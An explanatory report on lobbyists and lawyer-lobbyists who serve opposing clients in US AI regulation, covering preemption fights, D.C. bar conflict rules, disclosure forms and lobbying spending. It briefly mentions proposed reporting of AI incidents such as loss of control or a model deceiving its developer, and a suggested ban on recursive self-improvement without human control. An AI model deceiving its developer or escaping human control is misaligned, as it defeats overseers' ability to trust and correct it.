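# Lawyers, lobbyists and consultants who serve opposing clients, and their effect on AI regulation

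## What policy intermediaries do and what neutrality means in their work

A policy intermediary is a professional paid to act as a go-between for an interested party and government. Lobbyists are the most familiar example, but lawyers, consultants and people who organise talks between opposed groups do much of the same work. Most of them serve several clients at once, and those clients may want different laws. The usual defence of this arrangement is client neutrality, the norm that a professional may serve any lawful client without endorsing the client's aims.

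Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Their clients include AI developers, chip makers, record labels and academic publishers, whose interests conflict on several issues. If the same few firms argue for both sides, the resulting laws could differ from those that would have passed if each side had its own advocates. Whether they do differ, and in which direction, is mostly an open question.

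### Who the intermediaries are

A contract lobbyist works for an outside firm that clients hire, while an in-house lobbyist works directly for one organisation. Clients pay the firm, often through a monthly retainer, and can end the contract. But a contract lobbyist also has to satisfy the legislators and staff who decide whether to return a call. A lobbyist who misleads a congressional office for one client risks losing the access that every other client is paying for.

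Many organisations use both kinds. Stephenson and Jackson (2010) point out in *Lobbyists as Imperfect Agents* that trade associations fit neither very well, because an association employs its lobbyists directly but has many members, who can disagree.

A lawyer-lobbyist is a member of the bar who lobbies. Lawyer-lobbyists too are paid by the client, usually through a law firm, and need officials to stay willing to listen. They also answer to the bar, which can discipline them and whose conflict rules may bind them where they would not bind a lobbyist without a law licence.

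Policy consultants sell research, strategy or messaging and may never speak to an official. Their clients can be companies, trade groups or government agencies, and they have to satisfy whoever commissioned the work. The same firm often does both consulting and lobbying. Bloomberg Government found that Forbes Tate Partners was among the top 20 lobbying firms by AI-related revenue in 2025, but the firm works on AI messaging strategy for the defence company TurbineOne and has not registered as its lobbyist.

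A convener brings opposed parties together. The money may come from a foundation, the participants' membership fees or a public budget. Whoever pays, the convener has to keep all the participants content enough to come back, so it has a reason to avoid any outcome that would make one of them leave.

Legislators sometimes do this job themselves. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised off-the-record meetings on AI for senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), who objected at the time, call that a consequential mistake in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. Their complaint also applies to private conveners. People bargain more freely in closed meetings, but outsiders can't tell what they conceded.

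### The ordinary work

Much of a policy intermediary's work is monitoring government activity for clients. A company that makes medical software has no reason to read every draft bill, so it pays someone who does. On 4 June 2026, two members of the House of Representatives released a long draft called the Great American AI Act. The next day, the law firm DLA Piper published a briefing, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), which explained the draft's rules on transparency, audits and state law. Stephenson and Jackson argue that such monitoring matters most in arcane fields and for large membership bodies, where no single member has much incentive to follow the government's activities.

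Intermediaries also advise clients on which policy goals to pursue. Stephenson and Jackson cite a researcher who asked industry executives to name their firms' top priorities in federal health policy. The most common answer was "Whatever our firm's lobbyists say they are."

Their other example resembles the present argument over AI. American car makers opposed federal pollution standards until the 1960s, when they began to support them. The idea apparently came from Lloyd Cutler, a prominent Washington lawyer with clients in the industry. States were starting to pass anti-pollution laws, and Cutler advised the companies that they would do better under a single federal statute that displaced the state laws, which lawyers call preemption. The companies' interests were the same as before, but their lawyer had changed his view of how to serve them.

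Drafting turns a policy goal into words that a court will later read. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026 that grew out of the June draft, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas. A hospital that adapts a purchased model might or might not count as a "developer". Lobbyists for hospitals and for a state attorney general would both want the definition settled before the vote, but in opposite ways.

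The remaining tasks, arranging meetings and arguing a client's case in them, are the ones people associate with lobbying. Personal contacts and skill at presenting a client's preferred policy favorably both matter here. TurbineOne's chief executive, Ian Kalin, told Bloomberg Government that the company needed "expert guides" to Washington, partly because many people in government are still unsure how one AI product differs from another. An adviser who explains the technology to these officials has some influence over how they see the problem before any argument about a bill begins.

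### Three meanings of neutrality

People in this trade call themselves neutral in at least three senses.

Client neutrality concerns the choice of clients. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer does not endorse a client's political or moral views by representing that client. Impartiality means treating the parties to a dispute without favour, as a mediator should. Non-partisanship means independence from political parties, though people in Washington often apply the term to firms that simply have good relations with both parties.

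Suppose a group of record labels hires a lobbyist to argue that AI developers must pay for the songs they use in training. She would have worked for the developers if they had called first, and she may work for them next year. That makes her client-neutral but not impartial, since her job is to win for the labels. If both sides had hired her to mediate a licensing deal, favoring the labels would have betrayed the developers.

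Non-partisanship is also distinct from neutrality on policy. BGR Group, which Bloomberg Government describes as bipartisan, counts the chip maker Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among its AI clients. Its good relations with Republicans and Democrats do not make it neutral between those clients and their critics. Campaigners can also be bipartisan while taking a side. In June 2026, more than 200 state legislators wrote to Congress to oppose preemption. They were almost evenly split by party, with 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

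Confusing one sense of neutrality with another has practical consequences. A congressional aide who hears that a firm "works with everyone" may assume that its summary of a dispute is impartial, when the phrase means only that the firm accepts many kinds of client.

### The disputes over AI, as of late 2026

Preemption is the largest American fight. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to attach a limit on state AI laws to a budget package, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that December. President Trump then signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of this is a statute. The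 privacy group EPIC has argued at each step that the administration cannot override state law by itself.

The June draft contained a three-year preemption clause. In the Washington Examiner article *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, objected that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". By November the debate had moved somewhat towards her position. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and on 19 November Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Who would decide whether a state law is more protective is still unsettled.

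*Who Is Lobbying on AI Regulation, and What They Actually Want*, from the trade site Everything-PR, gives a useful if slightly simplified account of the sides. It lists Meta, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz as supporters of one federal framework that overrides state law. The opponents it names are advocacy groups, state legislators and Anthropic, which gave $20 million to a network that defends state authority. A third, quieter group, including cloud providers and data-centre operators, cares more about permits, energy and government contracts than about preemption.

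The second dispute concerns safety duties for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The FRONTIER Act would require these companies to report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026). The official would also license outside bodies to verify developers' work. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed parts of this but objected to the preemption clause and the lack of a whistleblower channel.

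Senators went further in their September draft, which combined a legal duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. AI has since become an issue in the contest to lead the new Senate majority. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers, according to Giella (2026) in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. Senator John Hickenlooper has sent both candidates a letter asking for a plan and suggesting that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems advance themselves without human control (Office of Senator Hickenlooper,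 2026).

This second dispute differs from the first. OpenAI supports preemption, but its blueprint for a federal framework includes severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes those duties for relying on methods that do not exist yet. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic have backed competing bills on liability for catastrophic harm.

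The opposing sides are different on copyright. Developers say that training on protected works is fair use, which needs no licence, while record labels, songwriters and publishers want permission and payment. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and the songwriters' society ASCAP paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic or Apple did. Bloomberg Government counted at least 41 lawsuits against AI companies by early 2026, and the defendants include both OpenAI and Anthropic, which oppose each other in Illinois. Whether two clients are adverse depends on the question, so a firm that serves both may have a conflict on one bill but not on another.

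Europe already has its main statute, the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 with duties that phase in over several years. In 2025, companies including Airbus and the French developer Mistral asked for a pause, and that November the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due in August 2026. Civil-society groups such as European Digital Rights opposed the loosening. Lobbying there has largely concerned dates, definitions and exemptions, detailed work that clients tend to give to specialists.

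### What US disclosure forms record

Most of what outsiders know about who works for whom in Washington comes from reports filed under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. A lobbying firm must file a quarterly report, form LD-2, for each client. The report lists the client's name, the firm's approximate income from that client, the individual lobbyists, the issues and bills they lobbied on, and the chambers or agencies they contacted.

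In *Feeling the Elephant*, the newsletter writer cainhillier examines one such report. Microsoft paid $60,000 in the last quarter of 2024 to West Front Strategies, a lobbying firm that is now part of S3 Group. The firm named three lobbyists, all trained lawyers, two of whom had worked in the offices of senators from opposite parties. A single entry covered artificial intelligence, cloud computing, supply-chain security, privacy, government surveillance and the liability of online platforms, while antitrust and patent bills appeared in separate entries. The report does not show how much of the $60,000 was for work on AI, or which officials the three lobbyists met.

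Searching thousands of reports by keyword does not help much. "Safety" may refer to protecting children online or to keeping AI systems under control. "Preemption", in reports filed before mid-2025, nearly always concerned banks. Bloomberg Government's $130 million total also includes money for unrelated work, because firms need not divide their income by issue. It leaves out in-house lobbying and all unregistered advice, and there is no good way to estimate how much these errors offset each other.

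The statute's definition of a lobbyist leaves a large gap for unregistered advice. It covers only someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and, over three months, spends at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. It doesn't cover a consultant who writes the strategy and leaves the meetings to others, which is how TurbineOne's fees to Forbes Tate can go unreported.

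For anyone studying adverse clients, the most awkward omission from the reports is the client's position. A firm has to list a bill but need not state whether its client supports or opposes it. The reports can therefore show that two clients hire the same firm, and even that the same lobbyist works for both. To learn whether the clients wanted opposite things, a researcher has to check public letters, testimony or the clients' own statements.

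### Three possible effects

An intermediary with clients on several sides could affect AI rules in three ways.

One way these intermediaries can affect AI regulation is by passing on information. A lobbyist who works for both a model developer and a publisher hears what each fears and would settle for. Some of that may reach lawmakers, who then understand the dispute better than either client alone would have let them. Some may also reach the other client, which could harm the client who shared it.

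A lobbyist may also argue less hard for one client to avoid damaging another, or to keep a friendship with a committee chair. Clients are seldom in the room, so they have trouble noticing. Stephenson and Jackson treat this as an instance of the agency problem, the gap between what a client wants and what a hired agent does when the client cannot fully observe the agent.

The last is brokerage, which means carrying offers between opponents and drafting terms that both can accept. Someone both sides already trust and pay is well placed to do it.

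Softening and brokerage are hard to tell apart from outside. If a strict audit requirement becomes voluntary between two drafts of a bill, the client that wanted the strict version may have traded it for something it valued more, its lobbyist may have given it up without pushing hard, or the sponsors may have lacked the votes. The bill's text and the lobbyist's LD-2 report would look the same in all three cases.

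## The rules that decide when one firm may serve opposing clients

No federal statute, including the Lobbying Disclosure Act, prohibits a lobbyist from working for both sides of a bill. A few states have their own conflict laws. The other binding American rules come from the legal profession, so they apply mainly to lawyer-lobbyists and the law firms that employ them.

The most detailed guide to those rules for Washington is the D.C. Bar's *Ethics Opinion 344*, which its legal ethics committee published in July 2008. The committee's opinions are advisory, but the rules they interpret bind D.C. lawyers. The opinion was still on the Bar's official list, *Ethics Opinions 210-Present*, in July 2026.

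### Representation is not endorsement

Client neutrality rests on Rule 1.2(b) of the American Bar Association (ABA) model rules, under which representing a client does not mean endorsing the client's views. Individual states adapt the model rules for their own lawyers. Warner (2021), in *The Role of Attorney Conscience*, calls Rule 1.2(b) a rule of "attorney amorality" and defends it. *Showcase Panel III*, a recorded debate among lawyers, cites the official comment that the rule exists so that people can get a lawyer even if they cannot pay or their cause is unpopular. It traces the idea to John Adams, who defended the British soldiers involved in the Boston Massacre.

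That purpose applies to some AI policy clients more than others. A chip maker that can choose among dozens of lobbying firms is unlikely to go unheard, but a small group with an unpopular view might. According to Wendel's *Lawyer Shaming* (2022), lawyers almost unanimously accept the non-endorsement view, though many scholars dispute it.

Rule 1.2(b) also doesn't address a client's worry about divided loyalty. A developer whose lobbyist also works for a hostile campaign wants to know whether she is still trying hard, and may not care what she privately believes. Rule 1.7, which covers conflicts of interest, governs that question.

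### How the conflict rules treat lobbying

In December 2007, a separate D.C. committee held that lobbying Congress is not the practice of law, so people without a law licence may do it from Washington offices. The ethics committee then concluded in Opinion 344 that lawyers who lobby must still follow the conflict rules, because D.C.'s rules define a lawyer's "matter" to include "lobbying activity", words that the D.C. Court of Appeals added in 1996. The same analysis covers agency rulemaking and the lobbying of state and local legislatures.

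The D.C. Bar's *Rule 1.7*, which the court last amended in 2025, separates conflicts that clients can waive from those they cannot. Rule 1.7(a) forbids a lawyer to "advance two or more adverse positions in the same matter", even if the clients consent, because the drafters thought that doing so would damage confidence in the adversary process. The committee borrowed an example from a lobbying manual. If a gun-control group hires a lobbyist to extend the ban on assault weapons, and the National Rifle Association calls the next day to hire her to oppose the extension, she must turn the NRA down.

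The ban applies to individual positions, and a single bill can involve several. Under the official comments, one lawyer may represent two parties in the liability phase of a lawsuit, even if they would disagree about damages, as long as she does not argue damages for both. The committee gave no example of a bill with many parts. The FRONTIER Act combines incident reporting, outside verification and preemption, and two clients who disagree about preemption may agree about the rest. Under the wording of the comments, a firm could apparently lobby for both on incident reporting if it argued preemption for at most one of them. It would still have to deal with the conflicts that require consent.

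Under the general duty of loyalty in Rule 1.7(b)(1), a lawyer may not take a position against her own client without consent, even in an unrelated matter where someone else represents that client. This would be the most demanding rule for lobbying firms if it applied to them, but it covers only matters "involving a specific party or parties". The D.C. Bar's committee traced that phrase to the federal law on what officials may do after leaving government, where it had long excluded legislation and general rulemaking, and decided that it must mean the same thing in both places. The rule would therefore cover a company's application for a licence to export chips but not a bill on chip exports. It covers bills only in rare cases, such as a private relief bill that benefits a named person.

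The drafters also had a practical reason for leaving lobbying out. Positions on bills change, and new participants appear late. A lawyer who had to ask every existing client for its view before taking on a lobbying job might harm the new client just by asking. So under the comments, except in matters with specific parties, a lawyer need not ask clients about all their interests unless a conflict is already apparent. A lawyer who unknowingly lobbies against a client has not broken the rule. This gives a firm some reason to avoid learning about conflicts. The only check is a standard of reasonableness, which may depend on whether the firm has an effective system for finding them.

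Rules 1.7(b)(2) to (4), which lawyers often call the punch-pulling rules, do apply to lobbying. Under (b)(2) and (b)(3), a lawyer needs consent if her work for one client is likely to impair her work for another. Under (b)(4), she also needs consent if her own interests or her duties to a third party may distort her judgment. The drafters imagined a lawyer who lobbies less forcefully on a bill for client A because she fears angering client B, a large client she represents only in court. She has a conflict even if B takes no interest in the bill. The test is whether an objective observer would reasonably doubt her zeal.

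Clients can waive these conflicts under Rule 1.7(c) only if the lawyer reasonably believes she can represent each client competently and diligently, and each client gives informed consent after full disclosure. Consent does not have to be in writing, but the lawyer has the burden of proving it. Full disclosure can be impossible in lobbying. If a developer has told its lawyer in confidence what it would settle for, and another client could not judge the conflict without knowing that, the lawyer cannot obtain valid consent and has to decline the work.

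Firms can also seek consent in advance, but this is usually valid only if the waiver specifies the types of opposing client and work, or if the client has its own independent lawyer. A large AI company can sign a broad waiver because it has in-house counsel, but a small non-profit often has no lawyer and would need a much more specific waiver. Neither kind of client can waive Rule 1.7(a).

### The tax-break case

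The D.C. Bar's committee considered a question that did not involve AI. A lawyer wants to lobby Congress for a special tax break for Client X, knowing that it will directly disadvantage Client Y, whom she represents in another matter.

Rule 1.7(a) does not bar her from lobbying for X, because nobody has asked her to argue Y's side. Rule 1.7(b)(1) does not bar it either, even if Y hires a different lobbyist to fight the tax break, because tax legislation has no specific parties. The remaining question is whether she would hold back in her work for X because of Y, and the committee said it had too few facts to decide. It advised her to consider telling X that Y stands to lose. If she has reason to think that knowing Y's position might weaken her efforts, she needs X's informed consent and a reasonable belief that she can still do the job well. She may also need Y's consent if the lobbying could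 damage her work for Y.

The committee began with X, the client who stands to gain, because these rules protect the quality of the lawyer's work, and X is the client whose lobbyist has a reason to hold back. The rules are not aimed at Y's financial loss in itself, though a large loss can still matter. According to the comments on Rule 1.7, a lawyer can seldom reasonably believe that she will serve both clients well when her work for one is likely to do substantial and material harm to the other's interests.

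### Two AI cases

Suppose a law firm lobbies for a developer that wants Congress to override state AI laws, and a coalition of state legislators asks the same firm to lobby against the bill. Rule 1.7(a) requires the firm to refuse, even if both clients consent. Giving the coalition to another partner would not help, because Rule 1.10 attributes one lawyer's conflicts to everyone in the firm. The committee also applied this to a law firm's non-lawyer lobbyists.

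Small changes in the facts make the case harder. If the coalition wanted only a weekly report on the bill's progress, the firm would arguably be advancing only the developer's position, and the issue would be whether it might hold back for one client to avoid harming the other. If both clients accepted floor preemption and wanted help with the wording, their positions might no longer be adverse. The comments allow a lawyer to represent several clients who are working out a common arrangement, but she must be impartial between them and warn them that she will not take either's side. She cannot represent them together if contentious negotiations between them are already expected. Two clients who have spent a year attacking each other's bills would probably fail that test.

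Now suppose the firm lobbies for the developer on preemption and for an AI safety group only on federal research funding. The group opposes preemption and has another lobbyist for that issue. Under Opinion 344, the firm can usually accept both clients, because it argues only one side of preemption and Rule 1.7(b)(1) does not apply to bills. The firm may therefore lobby against a client's known and strongly held position.

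The firm must also consider whether either client would get worse service. A lobbyist might soften the developer's case against state AI laws because the group's staff are her friends. She might also mention the group's funding request less often to a committee chair whose help the developer needs. The firm would need the developer's consent in the first situation and the group's in the second. If there is no reasonable doubt about its service to either client, Rule 1.7 does not require the firm to tell the group about its work for the developer. The group could still find the developer's name in the firm's LD-2 lobbying reports.

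The arrangement is also fragile. If the group's director asked the lobbyist to speak briefly against preemption at the end of a funding meeting, she would have to refuse, because arguing that side as well would create the conflict that no client can waive and force her to withdraw.

### Positional conflicts

Lawyers use a separate term, positional conflict, for taking inconsistent positions for different clients in unrelated matters. The D.C. Bar's *Ethics Opinion 265*, from 1996, concerned a lawyer who represented neglected children and foster parents hoping to adopt. An association of foster parents wanted her as its general counsel, and it might ask her to argue for legal rules that would hurt her individual clients in their own cases. In the committee's extreme example, a lawyer finishes an argument before an appeals court, then returns to the podium for the next case and argues the opposite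 position on the same question.

A lawyer may seek large punitive damages for one client and, years later, argue for another that punitive damages should not exist. The committee tied this to Rule 1.2(b), since a lawyer who argues for a client is not necessarily giving her own view. But if she argues both positions at once, she may lose credibility with the people she is trying to persuade, and a win for one client may defeat the other.

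A mere possibility of harm is not enough to require consent. The committee looked for concrete effects and listed five things to consider:

- how the two forums are related
- how central the legal issue is to each matter
- how directly the positions clash
- whether the clients are racing for the first ruling on an unsettled question
- whether a reasonable observer would expect the lawyer to hesitate, or be less aggressive, for one of them

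The committee applied this to positions taken on legislation as well as those taken in court. *Climate Change and Positional Conflicts of Interest* also treats the problem as extending beyond litigation.

In a plausible AI example, a firm's lawyers argue in court that a developer's training on books is fair use, while its lobbyists ask Congress, on behalf of a publisher, to require licences. These positions are compatible, since existing law may permit something that a new law should forbid. But a publisher's lobbyist would also want to tell Congress that the new law only confirms what courts should already hold, which would contradict the firm's argument for the developer. A cautious lobbyist would leave this out, and the publisher would lose a useful argument and might never know.

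Anderson argues in *Legal Doubletalk and the Concern with Positional Conflicts* that this kind of silence is more likely to indicate an ethical problem than an open contradiction is. A lawyer who openly contradicts herself has resisted the pressure to trim her arguments, which Anderson takes as a sign that both clients are getting full service. Her argument is persuasive about motives, but it does not remove the problem of credibility. In a note on positional conflicts for litigators, the law firm Stinson asks whether judges will discount a firm's arguments if they know it is on both sides. A congressional aide could discount a firm's arguments for the same reason.

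The D.C. Bar originally proposed a much broader rule, which would have required consent whenever new work was likely to harm a client's "other interests", which could include its interests as a business competitor. The Bar withdrew the proposal after critics objected that existing clients would gain a veto over new ones and that lawyers would become less willing to take unpopular or unpaid cases. Under the current comments, a firm may usually represent two clients that compete in business, so it can generally act for OpenAI and Anthropic at once if their positions do not conflict in its work.

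### How a law firm can take lobbying outside the conflict rules

A D.C. lawyer can avoid most of this by offering lobbying as something other than legal work. Rule 5.7 covers "law-related services", which people without a law licence may also provide, and its comments list legislative lobbying as an example. The lawyer must keep the lobbying distinct from her legal practice, for instance by running it through a separate company. She must also take reasonable steps to ensure clients know that they are not receiving legal services and do not have the protections of a lawyer-client relationship. If she does both, the conflict rules, including the ban in Rule 1.7(a), no longer apply to the lobbying.

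The lawyer has the burden of proving that the client understood. A publicly held corporation needs less explanation than an individual. If the legal and lobbying work cannot be separated, notice is not enough. The D.C. Bar's committee agreed with a lobbying manual that lawyers who lobby from within a traditional law firm will normally remain subject to the full rules.

A client who accepts these terms still has some protection. According to the comments on Rule 5.7, which the D.C. Court of Appeals (2026) published along with proposed changes, other law applies when the conduct rules do not, such as the law on what an agent owes a principal. The ban on dishonesty and fraud also still covers the lawyer. But the protection may be weaker, and clients may not expect that, since they often hire a lawyer-lobbyist because she is a lawyer, as Todd (2008) observes in *When Lawyers Lobby*.

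Proposed changes to D.C.'s rules could make firms that combine law and lobbying more common. D.C. already lets lawyers share ownership of a firm with some non-lawyers, including lobbyists, if the firm's "sole" purpose is legal services. The Bar wants to change "sole" to "principal" and let such firms sell law-related services too. It would also add "government relations" to the list of examples of those services. Lobbyists who own part of a firm would still have to promise to follow the lawyers' rules, and would now have to take a course on them, according to *What You Need to Know About Proposed Changes to Rules* (Soysal, Mason and Carroll, 2026). The court invited comments until August 2026.

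Besides these duties to clients, lawyers owe a separate duty to legislators. Rule 3.9 of the D.C. Rules of Professional Conduct requires a lawyer who represents a client before a legislative body to disclose that she is acting for someone else. It does not require her to list her other clients.

### Lobbyists who are not lawyers

No bar regulates lobbyists at firms with no connection to a law practice. The National Institute for Lobbying & Ethics, an American professional association, has a code that resembles Rule 1.7. Under the code, lobbyists should avoid arguing a position for one client while representing another with a conflicting position on the same issue, and should get consent when work for one client may seriously harm another. But the code is voluntary, and a lobbyist who ignores it can keep lobbying.

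Some states have binding laws. In Washington State, lobbyists must make full disclosure to an employer and get its written consent before representing an interest they know to be adverse to it. Texas restricts lobbying for clients whose interests are directly adverse on closely related matters. A Texas lobbyist can continue only if she reasonably believes that neither client's representation will suffer, promptly notifies both, and files a statement with the state's ethics commission. The Texas rule is more lenient than D.C.'s rule for lawyers, who may never take directly opposing sides in the same matter, even with their clients' consent.

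Other state laws rely on disclosure. In Iowa, Colorado and Massachusetts, lobbyists report each client's name and position on a bill. These reports do not prevent anyone from serving both sides, but unlike the federal LD-2 form, they let outsiders see when it happens.

The 1997 version of Canada's federal code for lobbyists required informed consent before a lobbyist could represent competing interests. The version in force since July 2023 has no equivalent rule. Its conflict rules deal with lobbyists' relations with officials, and cover gifts, hospitality, and lobbying by people to whom an official might feel obliged.

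In Britain, a 2014 statute requires consultants who lobby ministers and the most senior civil servants to register and name their clients. They must also state whether they follow a code of conduct, but the statute does not specify what the code should contain on conflicts of interest. The Public Relations and Communications Association, a trade body, lets its members represent clients with conflicting interests, as long as the existing client first has a chance to exercise any rights under its contract. The Chartered Institute of Public Relations asks its members to declare conflicts to clients in writing.

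The European Union's Transparency Register has had a common code for those who lobby the Parliament, the Council and the Commission since 2021. The code covers honesty and proper conduct towards those institutions. Consultancies must declare their clients and roughly what each pays, but they may serve competing clients.

The official Canadian and EU codes mainly protect officials from improper influence, while the American rules for lawyers protect clients from disloyal lawyers. A firm could follow both sets of rules and still tell a legislator very little about its other clients.

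### Agreements that limit whom a firm may serve

A client that wants more loyalty than the rules guarantee can ask for it in a contract. For example, a developer might hire a firm on condition that it takes no work from the developer's critics. Before September 2025, such a promise could also widen a D.C. lawyer's ethical duties. The D.C. Court of Appeals (2025) ended this, so breaking the promise is now only a contract issue unless the new client creates a conflict under the ordinary rules.

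The judges declined to ban such promises, since it can be reasonable for a lawyer to work for only one client for a time. They added a warning against restrictions that "unduly interfere with the general ability of clients to obtain lawyers". If a few large AI companies bought exclusivity from most of the firms that know the subject, their opponents could have trouble hiring anyone experienced.

The same order narrowed the definition of a client's secret, which generally no longer includes a lawyer's knowledge of the regulatory environment in which the client works. A lawyer-lobbyist who learns how the Commerce Department handles AI while working for a developer can therefore use that knowledge for a publisher, but she still may not reveal the developer's own plans.

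Agreements with the government raise a different problem, because the government is often the other side. In 2025, nine law firms made deals with President Trump to avoid punitive executive orders and promised $940 million in free legal work for causes he supported, according to the ABA Journal's *Law firm deals with government have ethical implications*. That October, the D.C. Bar issued *Ethics Opinion 391*, which covers lawyers whose agreements with a government "may limit or shape their law practices" but does not mention the nine firms' deals. Nearly every state has versions of the three rules the opinion relies on, according to the legal ethics blog The Law for Lawyers Today.

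Rule 1.7(b)(4) covers conflicts that come from a lawyer's own interests. Suppose a firm has an agreement with the federal government, and a state asks it to defend the state's AI law against the federal task force, or a safety group asks it to lobby against the preemption that the White House wants. The firm's lawyers might hold back for fear of provoking the government. One lawyer's personal conflict does not normally extend to her colleagues, but here the whole firm could share it.

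The firm could ask the client to waive the conflict, turn the work down, or try to remove the cause. The D.C. Bar's committee doubted that waivers would work. A firm that does not know what might trigger retaliation cannot fully disclose the risk, so the client cannot give informed consent. If the terms are vague, or the government can change them on its own, the firm also cannot be sure it has removed the cause. The Justice Department widens the conflict further by treating a lawyer's opposition to any part of the federal government as a conflict with the entire executive branch.

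Rule 5.6(b) bars lawyers from settling a dispute on terms that restrict their right to practise. The ABA adopted its version in 1983 for settlements between private parties. Brody and Rulli (2026) argue that government pressure is now the greater threat to people's access to lawyers. D.C.'s rule is broader than the ABA's, partly because the D.C. Bar deliberately deleted the word "private" in 1986. The rule applies to the lawyers on both sides, so a government lawyer who negotiates such a deal could break it too.

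Under the last rule, Rule 5.4(c) on professional independence, an official who recommends a firm to a client may not then direct the firm's judgment for that client. The committee did not declare any agreement improper, but told lawyers to examine their own agreements against these rules. It did not address whether a firm that signed under coercion would have a defence.

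## How often AI lobbyists and law firms serve rival clients

Many AI lobbyists have several clients with an interest in AI. It is much harder to establish how often those clients want opposite things, because federal filings omit clients' positions. Campaign groups and journalists have counted lobbyists, revenue and shared firms, and a few individual cases are on record, but this evidence doesn't show how many clients have opposing interests.

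### The size of the trade

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that opposes preemption, made the broadest count of AI lobbyists for *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026). The group searched House lobbying records for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. It found that 3,570 people lobbied on these subjects at least once in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332, or 11%, in 2022. Over the same three years, the number of clients rose from just over 300 to more than 1,000.

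Tanglis and O'Grady also counted every pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so a lobbyist with five AI clients counts five times. They found 6,110 pairs in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022. Dividing by the number of lobbyists gives an average of about 1.7 AI clients each in 2025, up from about 1.3 in 2022. In-house lobbyists normally have one employer, so the average for contract lobbyists must be higher.

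Some of this growth probably happened without anyone taking on a new client. A lobbyist may have the same ten clients as in 2022, but six of them now mention AI in their filings, up from one. Elizabeth Frazee, founder of the lobbying firm TwinLogic Strategies, described something similar in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025): "We are working on AI with almost every single one of our clients." If so, conflicts over AI can arise between clients whom a lobbyist took on for other reasons.

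Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the pairs in 2025, so most overlaps are probably between two businesses. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients made up the rest. Overlaps between businesses can still be harmful because businesses disagree about AI too. Public Citizen's category for media and entertainment companies includes Meta and Google, which train models, as well as News Corp and Netflix, which own a lot of material that developers might want to train on.

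Bloomberg Government put lobbying firms' AI-related income at almost $92 million for the first three quarters of 2025. The fourth quarter added a record $37.2 million, up 38% on a year earlier, bringing the annual total to almost $130 million. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% on the same quarter of 2025.

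These figures are inconsistent. A 36% rise to $53 million implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the supposed record of $37.2 million at the end of that year. Bloomberg Government may have widened its search in between, although the 2025 search was already wide, with keywords that included "robotics", "GPU" and "smart glasses". AI lobbying is clearly growing fast, but the difference between $37.2 million and $53 million is not a reliable measure of one quarter's growth.

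Mehlman Consulting earned the most in the first quarter of 2026, at just over $2.5 million, but that was less than 5% of the total, so a client that wants a firm free of its opponents' business should usually be able to find one. However, large clients tend to hire several firms, each of which has other clients. Anthropic added three outside firms at the end of 2025 and another three in the first half of 2026, according to Oprysko. Coretsu, a startup that sells AI tools to government, paid five firms in a single quarter.

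Many newer clients have no position on any bill. More than 100 organisations hired lobbyists on AI for the first time in early 2026, and Oprysko found that some mainly wanted government contracts while others just wanted to know what was coming. A firm can serve dozens of such clients without a conflict, at least until one of them takes a position on a bill.

The largest companies' lobbying spending kept rising in the third quarter. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any Big Tech company. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. Higher spending doesn't necessarily mean that rival companies share more lobbyists, because a company could double its budget by hiring its own staff.

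### Shared firms among six large companies

Issue One, a political reform group, has come closest to measuring client overlap. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI hired 307 lobbyists, 30 of whom worked at outside firms that represented two or more of the six companies, according to Issue One's *New report details how Big Tech injects huge sums into its influence* (2026).

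The companies had 324 lobbyists in the second quarter. Issue One put the number who worked at a shared firm at 30 in *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026) and at 31 in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), which it updated on the evening of 21 July. Both figures are a little under one in ten of the total.

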